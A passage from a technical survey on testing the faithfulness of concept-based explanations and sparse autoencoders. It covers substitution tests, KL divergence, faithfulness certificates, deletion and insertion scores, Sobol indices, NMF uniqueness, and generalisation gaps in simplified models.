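K_A = A(AᵀA + nμI)⁻¹Aᵀ

The training loss combines the squared reconstruction error with the difference between K_A y and K_Â y, averaged over random targets. The second term can't replace the first. Deshpande proves that the two operators are equal exactly when AAᵀ = ÂÂᵀ, so they stay equal if the reconstruction rotates or reflects every activation in the same way. For example, suppose the reconstruction swaps the first two channels of every activation. A new readout would compensate by swapping its weights, but the earlier frozen head, with logits 2a₁ and 2a₂, would reverse every prediction.

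Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 16,384 directions and about 32 active concepts per token. In each pair, one SAE was trained on squared error alone and the other on squared error plus the readout term. Adding the term reduced the readout error by 10.6–11.4% without increasing the reconstruction error.

Both SAEs in each pair then went through the substitution test. On 2,048 passages of ordinary web text, the KL divergence was 1.0% to 2.6% lower with the readout term. The second test used 2,048 prompts for indirect object identification, a task in which the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. The original model chose the right name 99.66% of the time. In all three pairs, the model was less accurate using the SAE with the readout term than using the one without it.

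| Pair | Output KL on web text | Accuracy on name prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% lower | 2.39 points lower |
| 2 | 2.6% lower | 0.88 points lower |
| 3 | 2.2% lower | 1.51 points lower |

The two results are compatible because names of this kind make up only a small part of ordinary text. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on such a choice. If the KL divergence doubled on those tokens and fell by 2% on all the others, the average would still fall by 1.9%, so no realistic threshold for the average would reveal the problem.

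The differences are small, and all three pairs come from one layer of one model. Deshpande planned the web-text test only to check that the KL divergence was no more than 1% worse, so the improvement was a secondary result. But accuracy dropped in every pair, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. An explanation of how a model chooses between names should therefore pass the substitution test on prompts that require this choice, whatever its score on general text.

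### What a certificate of faithfulness guarantees

All the results so far are measurements on samples. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, instead derive a bound that holds with high probability for new text from the same source. Their certificate limits the expected loss of the original language model, using measurements made through the SAE:

R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

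R(M) is the original model's expected loss. R(h) is the loss after substitution when the SAE is limited to concepts active on a separate calibration set. The term ε is the average absolute change in loss caused by the full SAE. The last term allows for new text that needs a concept missing from the calibration set. Here η is the probability of this happening, and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate R(h), ε and η on held-out text and add a margin for sampling error.

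The proof assumes that the test sequences are independent samples from the same distribution, that the model, SAE and set of concepts are fixed before testing, and that the loss is bounded. The experiments bound the loss by averaging the model's probabilities equally with a uniform distribution, which keeps every token's probability away from zero. The certificate therefore applies to this smoothed model and gives no guarantee for text from a different source.

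Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is below the loss of uniform guessing, which is a very weak requirement. If substitution raises the loss by ε, then R(h) is about R(M) + ε and the whole bound is about R(M) + 2ε. For Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, the smoothed loss is 5.29 bits per token and the loss of uniform guessing is 16.97. Ignoring the other terms, the certificate is non-vacuous whenever ε is below 5.84 bits. An increase of 5.84 bits means the geometric mean of the correct token's smoothed probability has fallen by a factor of about 57.

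The table shows what this allows in practice. The last column gives the bound that would remain with unlimited test data.

| Llama-3-8B layer | Output KL (bits) | Top-1 agreement | Limiting bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.05 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 16 | 5.93 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.87 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 1.11 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

Layer 20 receives a non-vacuous certificate even though the SAE changes the most likely next token in almost two-thirds of cases. At layer 30, it still does so in about a third. The experiments kept the 64 largest scores for every SAE, whether or not its designers intended this, so the same SAEs may do better in normal use.

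The bounds are also loose. With 10,000 test sequences, the certificate for layer 30 is 7.92 bits, and a stricter version that covers every possible set of concepts of the same size gives 13.74. Measuring the original model's loss directly gives a bound of 5.50. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the direct bound is tighter but say the certificate is meant to test whether the SAE preserves enough information to support any conclusions about the model. They add that the certificate doesn't address the meaning or causal role of individual concepts.

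The separate terms are more useful than the pass mark because they show why an SAE fails. At layer 4 of Llama-3-8B, ε alone is 10.4 bits, so the certificate would fail even with more test data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also traced the errors through the network and found that later layers had smaller errors to begin with and amplified them less. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2 small, so the advantage of later layers may not extend to other models.

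### How papers now report output error

Papers from 2026 still don't use a common measure. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) released SAEs for the Qwen3 family of language models and reported the change in loss and the explained variance, but not the KL divergence. They found that increasing the target number of active concepts from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance but generally brought the model's loss closer to the original.

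In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the concepts of each layer to predict those of the next, with a KL loss at the final layer. They chose the method's settings by the output KL on separate text. They also use KL in experiments on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by raising or lowering concept scores. The same nominal strength can disturb one method's outputs far more than another's, so they make the comparison fairer by matching the methods on how much they shift the output distribution, as measured by KL.

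Published KL values also differ in their units. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal use bits, so their 1.11 for layer 30 equals 0.77 in the natural-logarithm units used in earlier sections. Deshpande's main result is a ratio between two SAEs, so it shows which SAE preserves the output better but not whether either preserves it well.

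## Testing the individual concepts as well as their sum

The substitution test checks all the concepts at once, but people read a concept explanation mainly to learn which concepts mattered, such as the dirt and ski pants behind the "shovel" prediction. The reconstruction doesn't depend on the importance scores, so the test would give the same result if someone reversed the ranking. Checking the ranking requires changing some concepts and leaving the others alone.

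The two kinds of test can give very different results. In the vision-transformer test by Akash and colleagues, top-1 agreement was 0.98, but removing the concepts in order of importance gave a deletion score of only 0.02 on a scale that runs to almost 1. The head used the unchanged summary token, so its predictions depended little on the concepts.

### Importance under a linear head

With a linear head, a concept's importance is easy to calculate. If v is the head's weight vector for a class and b is its bias, the class's logit on the reconstruction is

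logit = b + Σⱼ uⱼ(v · wⱼ)

Concept j contributes uⱼ(v · wⱼ), its score times its weight. Apart from the bias, the contributions add up exactly to the logit.

The toy crop with a blade and a trunk has scores of 2 and 3 on the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its "chain saw" logit is the first number of the activation and its "woodland" logit is the third.

| Output | Blade concept | Trunk concept | Total |
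|---|---|---|---|
| "Chain saw" logit | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| "Woodland" logit | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Lead of "woodland" | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The blade concept raises the "woodland" logit by 2 and the "chain saw" logit by 4, so removing it would widen the lead of "woodland" from 1 to 3. Judged by the "woodland" logit alone, the concept would seem to support the prediction, so an importance score means little unless the paper states which output it refers to.

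In their unifying framework, Fel and colleagues treat importance scoring as attribution with concepts in place of pixels. They report that four standard attribution methods (Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE) achieve the best possible scores on three faithfulness measures at the penultimate layer. This makes sense for a linear head, where all four methods rank concepts by their contribution to the logit, and removing the largest contributions first lowers the logit as fast as possible. But the label also depends on the other logits, so this order may not be the fastest way to change the label.

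ACE measures a concept's importance as the share of images whose class score rises as they move towards the concept. This works badly with a linear head, because the move has the same effect on every image's class score, so each concept scores either 0% or 100%.

### Sobol indices

If the head has several layers, a concept's weight can change from image to image. A gradient measures the weight only for tiny changes, and Fel and colleagues argue in the CRAFT paper that gradients get noisier further from the output. CRAFT makes larger changes instead. For each concept it draws a random number mⱼ between 0 and 1, multiplies the concept's score by it, and runs the head on the result:

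Y = h((u ⊙ m)Wᵀ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. After many draws, the total Sobol index of concept j is the share of the variance in Y that involves mⱼ:

Sⱼ = E[Var(Y | all the other m's)] / Var(Y)

CRAFT compares outputs for draws that differ in only one concept. The index includes interactions, so two concepts that matter only when they occur together both receive credit.

For a linear head, the index has a simple form. Each mⱼ has the same variance, so if cⱼ is concept j's contribution to the output, then

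Sⱼ = cⱼ² / Σₖ cₖ²

The blade and trunk concepts contribute 40% and 60% of the "woodland" logit, but their Sobol indices are 0.31 and 0.69. Squaring the contributions exaggerates the larger one and removes the sign, so a concept that lowers a logit by 3 is rated as important as one that raises it by 3.

### Deletion, insertion and sparsity

Bhusal and colleagues used deletion and insertion, two procedures first developed for pixel heatmaps, to test the importance rankings produced by FACE and three earlier methods.

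Deletion starts from the full reconstruction. It sets the scores of the k most important concepts to zero, rebuilds the activations and measures the head's accuracy, Acc_k. Repeating this for every k from 1 to r gives the deletion score:

C-Del = (1/(r + 1)) · Σₖ (Acc₀ − Acc_k)

Insertion starts with every score at zero and restores the concepts in the same order. Its score is the area under the accuracy curve, where Acc_k is now the accuracy with k concepts restored:

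C-Ins = (1/r) · Σₖ (Acc_{k−1} + Acc_k)/2

A high deletion score means the predictions depend on the top concepts, while a high insertion score means a few concepts are enough to preserve them. The network classified all the test images correctly, so accuracy here is the same as agreement with its original predictions.

Bhusal and colleagues also measured how unevenly importance is spread, on the grounds that people find it easier to understand a few dominant concepts. With the importance scores sorted from smallest to largest, I₁ to I_r, the Gini index is

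C-Gini = Σᵢ (2i − r − 1)Iᵢ / (r · Σᵢ Iᵢ)

It is zero when all concepts are equally important. The table shows the results for ResNet-34.

| Method | ImageNet: C-Ins | C-Del | C-Gini | COCO: C-Ins | C-Del | C-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.429 | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.482 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.883 | 0.632 | 0.623 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 | 0.861 | 0.691 | 0.874 |
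| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 | 0.971 | 0.894 | 0.947 |

FACE had the highest score in every column. It also beat ICE and CRAFT on all three measures for MobileNetV2 and for the CelebA photographs of faces. The ACE results are harder to interpret because ACE doesn't rebuild activations and the paper doesn't explain how the formulas were adapted to it.

The KL term probably doesn't account for all of FACE's lead. When Bhusal and colleagues replaced it with the squared error of the logits, FACE's deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.891 to 0.824, still above CRAFT's 0.752, but its insertion score fell to 0.911, below CRAFT's.

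### How close FACE comes to the maximum

With 25 concepts, none of the three scores can reach 1. The arithmetic below isn't in the paper, but it follows from the paper's formulas.

The best possible deletion score is 25/26, or 0.96, which occurs when removing the top concept drops accuracy from 1 to 0. The maximum insertion score is 24.5/25, or 0.98, which occurs when adding the top concept restores every label. Accuracy then rises from 0 to 1 in the first step, so that step counts as half. The maximum Gini index is 24/25, or 0.96, which occurs when one concept has all the importance.

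A nearly useless dictionary could come close to all three. Suppose its first concept is the mean activation of the class and the other 24 contribute almost nothing. The first concept alone is enough to keep the label, as the mean-activation baseline showed, and deleting it would leave very little. This dictionary would explain the label of a train photo only by the photo's resemblance to the average photo of a train.

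The table compares this dictionary with one whose 25 concepts are equally important and each enough on its own to produce the label.

| Dictionary | C-Ins | C-Del | C-Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept for the whole class | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 25 equal concepts, each sufficient | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0 |
| FACE on COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

Both invented dictionaries have correct importance scores, but their deletion scores are almost as far apart as they can be. Deletion scores therefore improve with concentration as well as with a correct ranking. ICE has high insertion scores and low deletion scores, as we'd expect if several of its concepts can each support the prediction.

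FACE's Gini index on COCO averages 0.947, which implies that most of the importance typically falls on a single concept. The Gini formula gives the largest share of the importance a weight of 24/25 and the next largest 22/25, so if the top concept's share is s, the index is at most (22 + 2s)/25. The top concept's average share must therefore be at least 84%. Sobol indices exaggerate large contributions, so its share of the logit itself may be closer to two-thirds.

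The insertion score supports the same conclusion. It is only 0.009 below the maximum, so restoring a single concept must bring back the label for at least about three-quarters of the images, assuming the head never picks the right class when every score is zero. On ImageNet, the Gini index of 0.895 implies only that the top concept has at least about 40% of the importance on average. Two concepts with about 40% each and a third with the rest would give the same index.

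FACE starts from NNDSVD, which may encourage this concentration. The first NNDSVD direction is the leading singular vector of the activations, and for non-negative data this vector usually lies close to the mean. For the class "Golf", starting from NNDSVD gave scores of 0.98 for insertion, 0.92 for deletion and 0.95 for the Gini index. A random start gave 0.92, 0.39 and 0.68, even though both runs used the KL term.

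A dominant concept could also be an accurate description of the network. As Fel and colleagues explain in the CRAFT paper, activations for images of the same class tend to merge towards the end of a network, which blends separate concepts. To find the sub-concepts, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that score highest on an unclear concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. In a dictionary with one dominant concept, splitting that concept this way may be more informative than the other 24 concepts.

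The distribution of importance scores for each class would show how often one concept dominates. Comparing the top direction with the class's mean activation would show whether that concept represents a specific part, such as the front of a train, or the class as a whole. Reporting the accuracy after the first deletion and the first insertion would also help, since the averages don't show these numbers.

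The maximum scores also weaken the case for using 25 concepts, the number at which Bhusal and colleagues' scores levelled off. The maximum deletion score is 0.83 for 5 concepts, 0.96 for 25 and 0.98 for 50, so it also levels off around 25. Some of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if the concepts had been no better.

### Fixing the concept scores with language

Akash and colleagues also measured deletion and insertion in their comparison on 500 ImageNet classes. Their own method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), names each concept before fitting its direction.

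For each class, a language model proposes 25 short visual phrases, such as "tuning pegs" for an electric guitar. LAD then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to find where each phrase applies. It draws a small red circle at each position of a grid over the image and records the similarity between the circled image and the phrase. These similarities form a fixed matrix S, and LAD fits only the directions:

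min ½‖A − SWᵀ‖²_F, subject to W ≥ 0

Each row of A is the activation at one position. With S fixed, the problem is convex, unlike ordinary NMF. For a new image, however, LAD drops the CLIP similarities and computes the scores by non-negative least squares.

The table gives the results for ResNet-34 with 25 concepts per class.

| Measure | ICE | CRAFT | FACE | LAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 0.997 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
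| C-Ins | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.973 |
| C-Del | 0.545 | 0.808 | 0.939 | 0.902 |

Top-1 agreement is nearly the same for all the methods, but their deletion scores range from 0.545 to 0.939. ICE keeps almost every label but has by far the lowest deletion score. The pattern was similar on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, where ICE had an agreement of 0.995 and a deletion score of 0.631.

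An ablation, which removes part of a method to see what it contributes, shows the same gap more clearly. Akash and colleagues replaced the fixed language-based scores with learned ones, which turns LAD into plain NMF on the same activations. They kept the network, the 500 classes, the data splits and the number of concepts the same.

| Scores during fitting | Top-1 agreement | C-Ins | C-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
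| Fixed from language | 1.000 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| Learned | 1.000 | 0.942 | 0.507 |

Under FACE's formulas, removing the language scores raised the network's average accuracy across the 25 deletion steps from 6% to 47%. The two dictionaries must therefore divide up the evidence very differently, which no measure of top-1 agreement could have shown because both preserve every label.

Akash and colleagues conclude that language steers the fit towards directions that affect the classifier's predictions. The ablation shows that fixing the scores matters, but it doesn't test whether their meaning matters. Plain NMF may spread the evidence over many overlapping concepts, like the 25 equal concepts above. A useful control would fix the scores using random numbers or phrases written for a different class. If deletion stayed high, the meaning of the phrases would not explain the result.

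The deletion score also can't show that the names are right, because the calculation never uses them. Swapping the names "tuning pegs" and "maple neck" would leave the score unchanged. The contribution that LAD prints beside each name measures the concept's share of the reconstruction. It doesn't involve the head, so a concept could have a large share without affecting the prediction.

Akash and colleagues also report that LAD's scores improve as the vocabulary grows. They don't give their formulas. The table assumes they used FACE's, because in a test on photographs of the retina, all four methods had an insertion score of exactly 0.980, the maximum for 25 concepts under FACE's formula.

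| Concepts | C-Ins | Maximum | C-Del | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.860 | 0.909 |
| 25 | 0.973 | 0.980 | 0.902 | 0.962 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.990 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the insertion score comes from the rise in its maximum. The deletion score moves further from its maximum between 10 and 25 concepts and closer to it between 25 and 50, so the benefit of a larger vocabulary is less clear than it appears from the raw scores.

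### Deleted concepts and missing evidence

Setting concepts to zero can produce activations unlike any that the head received in training. A drop in accuracy might then reflect the unfamiliar input rather than the importance of the missing concept. Fel and colleagues measured how far full reconstructions lie from the nearest real activation, and on ResNet50 the distance was 0.29 for NMF and k-means and 0.36 for PCA. Deletion moves activations further from real ones because it removes parts of these reconstructions. CRAFT's random multipliers have the same problem, since they halve the concept scores on average.

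The problem is smaller for a linear head. Deleting a concept subtracts its contribution from the logits, even if the remaining activation is unusual. But once most of the concepts are deleted, the biases determine the label, and with every score at zero the head predicts the same class for every image.

This could help explain why FACE's deletion scores were only 0.635 and 0.649 on CelebA. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that decisions between four classes rely on fewer features. They also tested all four classes, so one of them must be the default class, which the head predicts when every concept is removed. Images of that class keep their label. A dictionary with one concept per class would score 0 on the default class and 0.96 on the other three, averaging 0.72. On ImageNet, the default class is unlikely to be among the ten they tested.

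Replacing a deleted score with an average score keeps the activation more realistic. The average should come from images of many classes. If it came only from the class under study, a concept present to the same degree in all of that class's images would seem to have no effect.

Another weakness is that deletion starts from the reconstruction rather than the original activation, so any evidence the dictionary missed is already gone. Passing the substitution test partly addresses this, because the reconstruction then gives the same prediction as the original activation before any concept is deleted. But the missing evidence might still have been enough to support that prediction without the deleted concept.

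The fourth toy crop shows how deleting a concept can mislead when the substitution test fails. Its activation is (5, 5, 3), which the head labels "chain saw", but its reconstruction is (4, 3, 5), which the head labels "woodland". Deleting the blade concept from the reconstruction leaves (0, 3, 3). The label is still "woodland", so the concept seems irrelevant. Subtracting the same concept from the original leaves (1, 5, 1), which removes the entire lead that "chain saw" had. Since the head is linear, the deletion shifts the logits by the same amount in both cases, so the results differ only because the starting points do.

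The starting point also affects how to interpret a low score. On photographs of skin lesions, LAD had a deletion score of only 0.418. Akash and colleagues noticed that its concepts mostly covered the edges of the lesions, and suggest that deleting them leaves the evidence inside the lesion intact. But if deletion started from the reconstruction, as in FACE, no evidence remained outside the concepts, so the lower-ranked concepts must have been enough to support the prediction.

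### Copying concepts from another image

Concept cloning avoids both setting scores to zero and discarding what the dictionary missed. *Why Fake?* (Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas, 2026) used it to study a detector that classifies face images as real or fake. The method learns two directions for each of 16 concepts, one for detecting the concept and one for adding it to an activation.

They split each activation x into a neutral base, where every concept detector is exactly at its threshold, and the concepts' deviations from that base:

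x = x_base + Σⱼ uⱼsⱼ

Here sⱼ is the direction that adds concept j. The base contains everything the concepts don't describe, so the two parts add up to the original activation exactly. Cloning combines the base of a source image with the concept scores of a target image:

x_new = x_base(source) + Σⱼ uⱼ(target)sⱼ

The rest of the network then runs on the new activation. If the concepts carry the evidence that the detector uses, the detector should make the same prediction as it does for the target. Vanian and colleagues found that the predictions matched in 87.34% of cases.

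The strength of this result depends on how they chose the pairs, which the paper doesn't specify. About 22% of the test images were real and 78% fake. If they paired images at random and the detector's predictions followed the same proportions, the source and target predictions would already match in about 66% of pairs. Cloning would then have closed about 63% of the remaining gap. If every pair combined a real image with a fake one, almost no predictions would match before cloning, and the result would be much stronger.

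Vanian and colleagues also corrected 99.8% of the detector's mistakes by adding or removing chosen concepts. This is weaker evidence, because they chose the changes to flip the label, and with two classes any large enough change in the right direction will flip it. They also used both success rates when choosing the number of concepts. A comparison with random directions of the same length would show how much the concepts contributed.

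Cloning takes its scores from a real image, but combining them with another image's base may still produce an unrealistic result. It also moves all the concepts together, so, like the substitution test, it can't identify which ones mattered. To study smaller changes, Vanian and colleagues altered concepts in sequence on 20 images. Removing concepts such as "fake mouth" and adding ones such as "real eyes" gradually moved the logits towards the opposite class.

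They chose concepts for these changes by sensitivity, which measures how strongly the output responds to a concept. High sensitivity doesn't mean the detector used the concept on actual data. One concept had a sensitivity of 0.98 towards "real", among the highest, although its detector didn't respond to any image in the training or test set. Copying one concept's score at a time from the target image would test individual importance better, because it only uses values that occur in actual images.

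## Judging what preserved predictions show about the explanation

A passed substitution test shows that the head didn't need whatever the reconstruction left out, at least on the tested inputs. A large failure shows that the reconstruction lost or distorted something the head uses, so an explanation based on it is incomplete.

A preserved prediction can show that the classifier didn't need the information left out of the reconstruction, but not that it didn't use it. Suppose a head outputs the larger of two channels and the activation is (3, 3). Rebuilding the activation as either (3, 0) or (0, 3) leaves the output at 3, so the head can do without either channel, but only while the other is present.

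In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of a set of concepts. A set is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when every other concept is erased. It is necessary, in their sense, if erasing it changes the prediction. They look for minimal sets of both kinds, which would lose the property if any concept were removed. Passing a substitution test shows only that the whole dictionary is sufficient.

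### Two dictionaries with the same predictions

The concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild the activations (2, 1) and (1, 2) exactly, and so do the concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2). All the scores and directions are non-negative, so NMF allows either dictionary. The head receives the original activations in both cases, so the KL divergence is zero for any head.

Suppose the head gives the class "bird" a logit equal to the sum of the two channels and gives "other" a fixed logit of 0.5, so it predicts "bird" for both activations. The table shows each dictionary's explanation of the prediction for (2, 1) and its deletion score over both activations, with concepts ranked separately for each activation.

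| | Concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Concepts (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Contributions to "bird" | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Label after deleting the top concept | "bird" | "other" |
| Minimal sufficient sets | either concept alone | the first concept |
| Minimal sets whose deletion changes the label | both concepts together | the first concept |
| Deletion score | 0.33 | 0.67 |

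In the left-hand dictionary, two concepts indicate a bird and either is enough for the prediction, while in the right-hand dictionary a single concept determines the prediction. Both descriptions are correct for this head. The deletion scores differ because the dictionaries divide the same evidence differently, as they did in the ablation of LAD.

New inputs can sometimes rule out a dictionary. The right-hand concepts can't exactly reconstruct the activation (3, 1), and the closest they get is (2.8, 1.4). The left-hand dictionary reconstructs it exactly, but it can do this for any non-negative activation because it has one concept per neuron, and readers learn nothing from those concepts that they couldn't learn from the neurons.

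### When a factorisation has only one answer

A factorisation is essentially unique if every alternative merely reorders the concepts or rescales them, for example by doubling a direction and halving its scores. NMF has this property only under certain conditions.

Separability is the easiest condition to picture. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces it to the analysis of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel. In that setting, every material in the scene must have at least one pixel that contains only that material. For concept scores, every concept must have at least one crop that contains only that concept.

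A weaker condition asks only that the scores be "sufficiently scattered". *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) defines it through a cone of possible score vectors x:

C = {x ≥ 0 : x₁ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) · ‖x‖}

The non-negative combinations of the rows of U must cover this whole cone, and a second requirement excludes certain rotations. An exact factorisation is essentially unique if W also meets this condition and the number of concepts equals the rank of the activation matrix.

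With two concepts, √(r − 1) is 1 and the cone is the entire quadrant of non-negative scores. Some input must then contain only the first concept and another only the second. This explains the toy example. In the left-hand dictionary, the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1) satisfy the condition, but their scores, (2, 1) and (1, 2), don't. In the other dictionary, the scores satisfy it but the concepts don't. If the data also included the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), the left-hand dictionary would meet both conditions and there would be no alternative to it.

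Real activations are unlikely to give two factors that both meet the condition. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that one factor typically meets it because it is sparse, but that both rarely do. One necessary requirement is simple to check. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that the rows must touch every face of the non-negative region, so each concept must have a score of exactly zero on some inputs. A dictionary fitted to a single class fails this check if one dominant concept is present in every crop.

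Concept methods don't meet the theorem's other requirements either. They use a few dozen concepts for activations that vary in hundreds of directions, and their reconstructions are far from exact. Uniqueness could still hold approximately, but these theorems don't prove it.

### Recovering the concepts behind the images

A unique answer can still be wrong. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) study when a method is guaranteed to recover the components that generated the images, such as a bird's wing colour and beak length. They assume the activation is e = Dz, where z holds the true component values and D is an invertible matrix. A method identifies the components if its scores equal z up to order and scale.

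| Method | What the components must satisfy | Directions in activation space |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | Perpendicular |
| Independent component analysis | Statistically independent, at most one Gaussian | Any independent directions |
| Disjoint mechanisms | Small changes in different components affect different pixels | Any independent directions |
| Independent mechanisms | Small changes in different components affect the image in perpendicular ways | Any independent directions |

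Leemann and colleagues devised the last two methods for components that occur together. In their example, a standard ResNet50 classified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern. Most photos of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, so darkness and carved pumpkins are correlated, and neither PCA nor independent component analysis is guaranteed to separate them. In tests on hundreds of trained models, the new methods matched the true components up to 29% better than competing methods.

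The guarantees require an encoder that preserves all the components and ignores changes in the image that no component explains. An analyst can't usually confirm this for a trained classifier. The result also concerns the images, not the prediction, so a method could separate pumpkins from darkness perfectly without showing which of the two the head relies on. If the head is linear and the method has found the right directions, an analyst could determine this from the head's weights.

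### Prediction alignment as an inductive bias

Bhusal and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They cite Locatello and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that unsupervised learning can't recover meaningful hidden factors without suitable assumptions, or inductive biases. They argue that matching the classifier's predictions is such a bias and helps separate useful concepts from spurious ones.

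The argument is right about one kind of ambiguity. Many reconstructions can have similar squared errors, and the KL term favours those that keep what the head uses. But both terms of FACE's objective depend on U and W only through their product. For any invertible matrix Q,

UWᵀ = (UQ)(Q⁻¹Wᵀ)

If all the new entries are non-negative, the second pair of factors is as good a solution as the first for any λ. In the two-activation example, both dictionaries give an objective of exactly zero. The KL term helps determine the reconstruction, but not how it is divided into concepts.

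Bhusal and colleagues draw stronger conclusions from their examples. For photos of grey-haired people, CRAFT's leading concept shows hair, ICE's shows the forehead and FACE's shows facial features. They infer that the network "actually relies on facial features". For rabbits, CRAFT ranks the head first and FACE ranks the body fur first. Bhusal and colleagues again prefer FACE's account.

FACE had the lowest KL divergence on the face photographs, so its reconstructions retained more of the information the classifier head uses. This is a reason to prefer its reconstruction, but it isn't evidence that facial features, rather than hair, produced the prediction, because dividing the same reconstruction into different concepts could rank hair first. Editing the photos would be a more direct test. If the network relies on the face, changing the hair colour should affect the prediction less than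 changing the facial features.

### Agreement that ends with the test set

So far the inputs have stayed the same. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified network that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on unfamiliar ones.

Their main experiments used strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to 10 deep. The team trained a small two-layer transformer on 200,000 such strings and scored how well it chose closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening ones. One set of 20,000 test strings used familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, but with different bracket types. Other sets of the same size used new patterns or deeper nesting. The original network was perfect on the familiar patterns, almost perfect on the new ones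 and about 75% accurate on the deeper strings.

The team then simplified the second attention layer, which compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to determine which earlier brackets affect the prediction. They collected these vectors from 1,000 training strings, found the directions that described them best, and projected every query and key onto the first few. As in the substitution test, they left the rest of the network unchanged.

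Four directions were enough to preserve nearly 100% of the predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the simplified network's predictions differed considerably from the original's, even though the original still handled these patterns almost perfectly. Replacing the vectors with cluster centres produced the same kind of gap. Anyone relying on either simplification would have underestimated how well the original network handles new patterns.

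Another simplification, which needed no data to fit, had each position attend only to its best-matching key. It matched the original network on everything except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate, so an analyst studying it would instead have overestimated the network.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java functions and tested them on more deeply nested code and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps varied with the type of prediction. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the gaps are larger when the model has to use one particular feature precisely than when many local clues point to the same answer.

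These experiments simplified queries and keys rather than the activations that concept methods usually decompose, so the size of the gap may differ for concept methods, but the same mechanism applies. Suppose a third channel is zero in every test image, and the dictionary has no concept for it. The reconstruction is exact on those images, so the test passes. On a new kind of image where that channel is active, the reconstruction discards it, even if the head depends on it.

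The familiar test strings were also new to the network, so the usual check on held-out inputs wouldn't have exposed the problem. If people will use an explanation to predict how a classifier will behave at night, in another hospital or on another camera, the substitution test needs inputs from those settings.

### The same output for a different reason

The jack-o'-lantern error shows how a misleading explanation can pass the test. In a simplified version with invented numbers, one channel responds to carved faces and another to dark backgrounds. The two channels are equally active in every correctly classified jack-o'-lantern photo, as in (3, 3), so a single concept, (1, 1), rebuilds these activations exactly. People name the concept "carved face" because its top crops show glowing carved faces.

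Suppose the head uses only darkness. The "jack-o'-lantern" logit equals the second channel, and the "traffic light" logit is fixed at 2. The substitution test passes with a KL divergence of zero, but the explanation attributes every prediction to carved faces.

A traffic light at night has the activation (0, 3). The head predicts "jack-o'-lantern", with a score of 3 against 2 for "traffic light". The best reconstruction is (1.5, 1.5), for which the head predicts "traffic light", with a score of 2 against 1.5. The test would therefore catch the faulty explanation on photos like this one, which the network misclassifies. CRAFT would include this photo, but FACE would not, because it uses only correctly classified images.

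An explanation can have high fidelity to a black-box model without reflecting the model's biases. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) treat this as a danger to people who rely on explanations. They developed a method for constructing misleading explanations, and their study with domain experts showed that such explanations can manipulate users' trust in a model.

The substitution test runs the network's own head, so a concept explanation can't replace the head's reasoning with an invented rule, as a separate model that merely imitates the predictions could. But the explanation can still be wrong if two features always appear together in the test images and the concept's name mentions the wrong one, as in the pumpkin example.

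When the head has several layers, equal outputs can also come from different intermediate steps, so Braun and colleagues added a penalty on the later layers.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue more generally against using reconstruction to validate explanations, focusing on the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a short English description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the original activation accurately.

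They give the example of a description with two parts. It says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part locates the activation, while the second claims to describe its role. The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation is faithful only if the role it gives an activation is the role that activation plays in producing the output.
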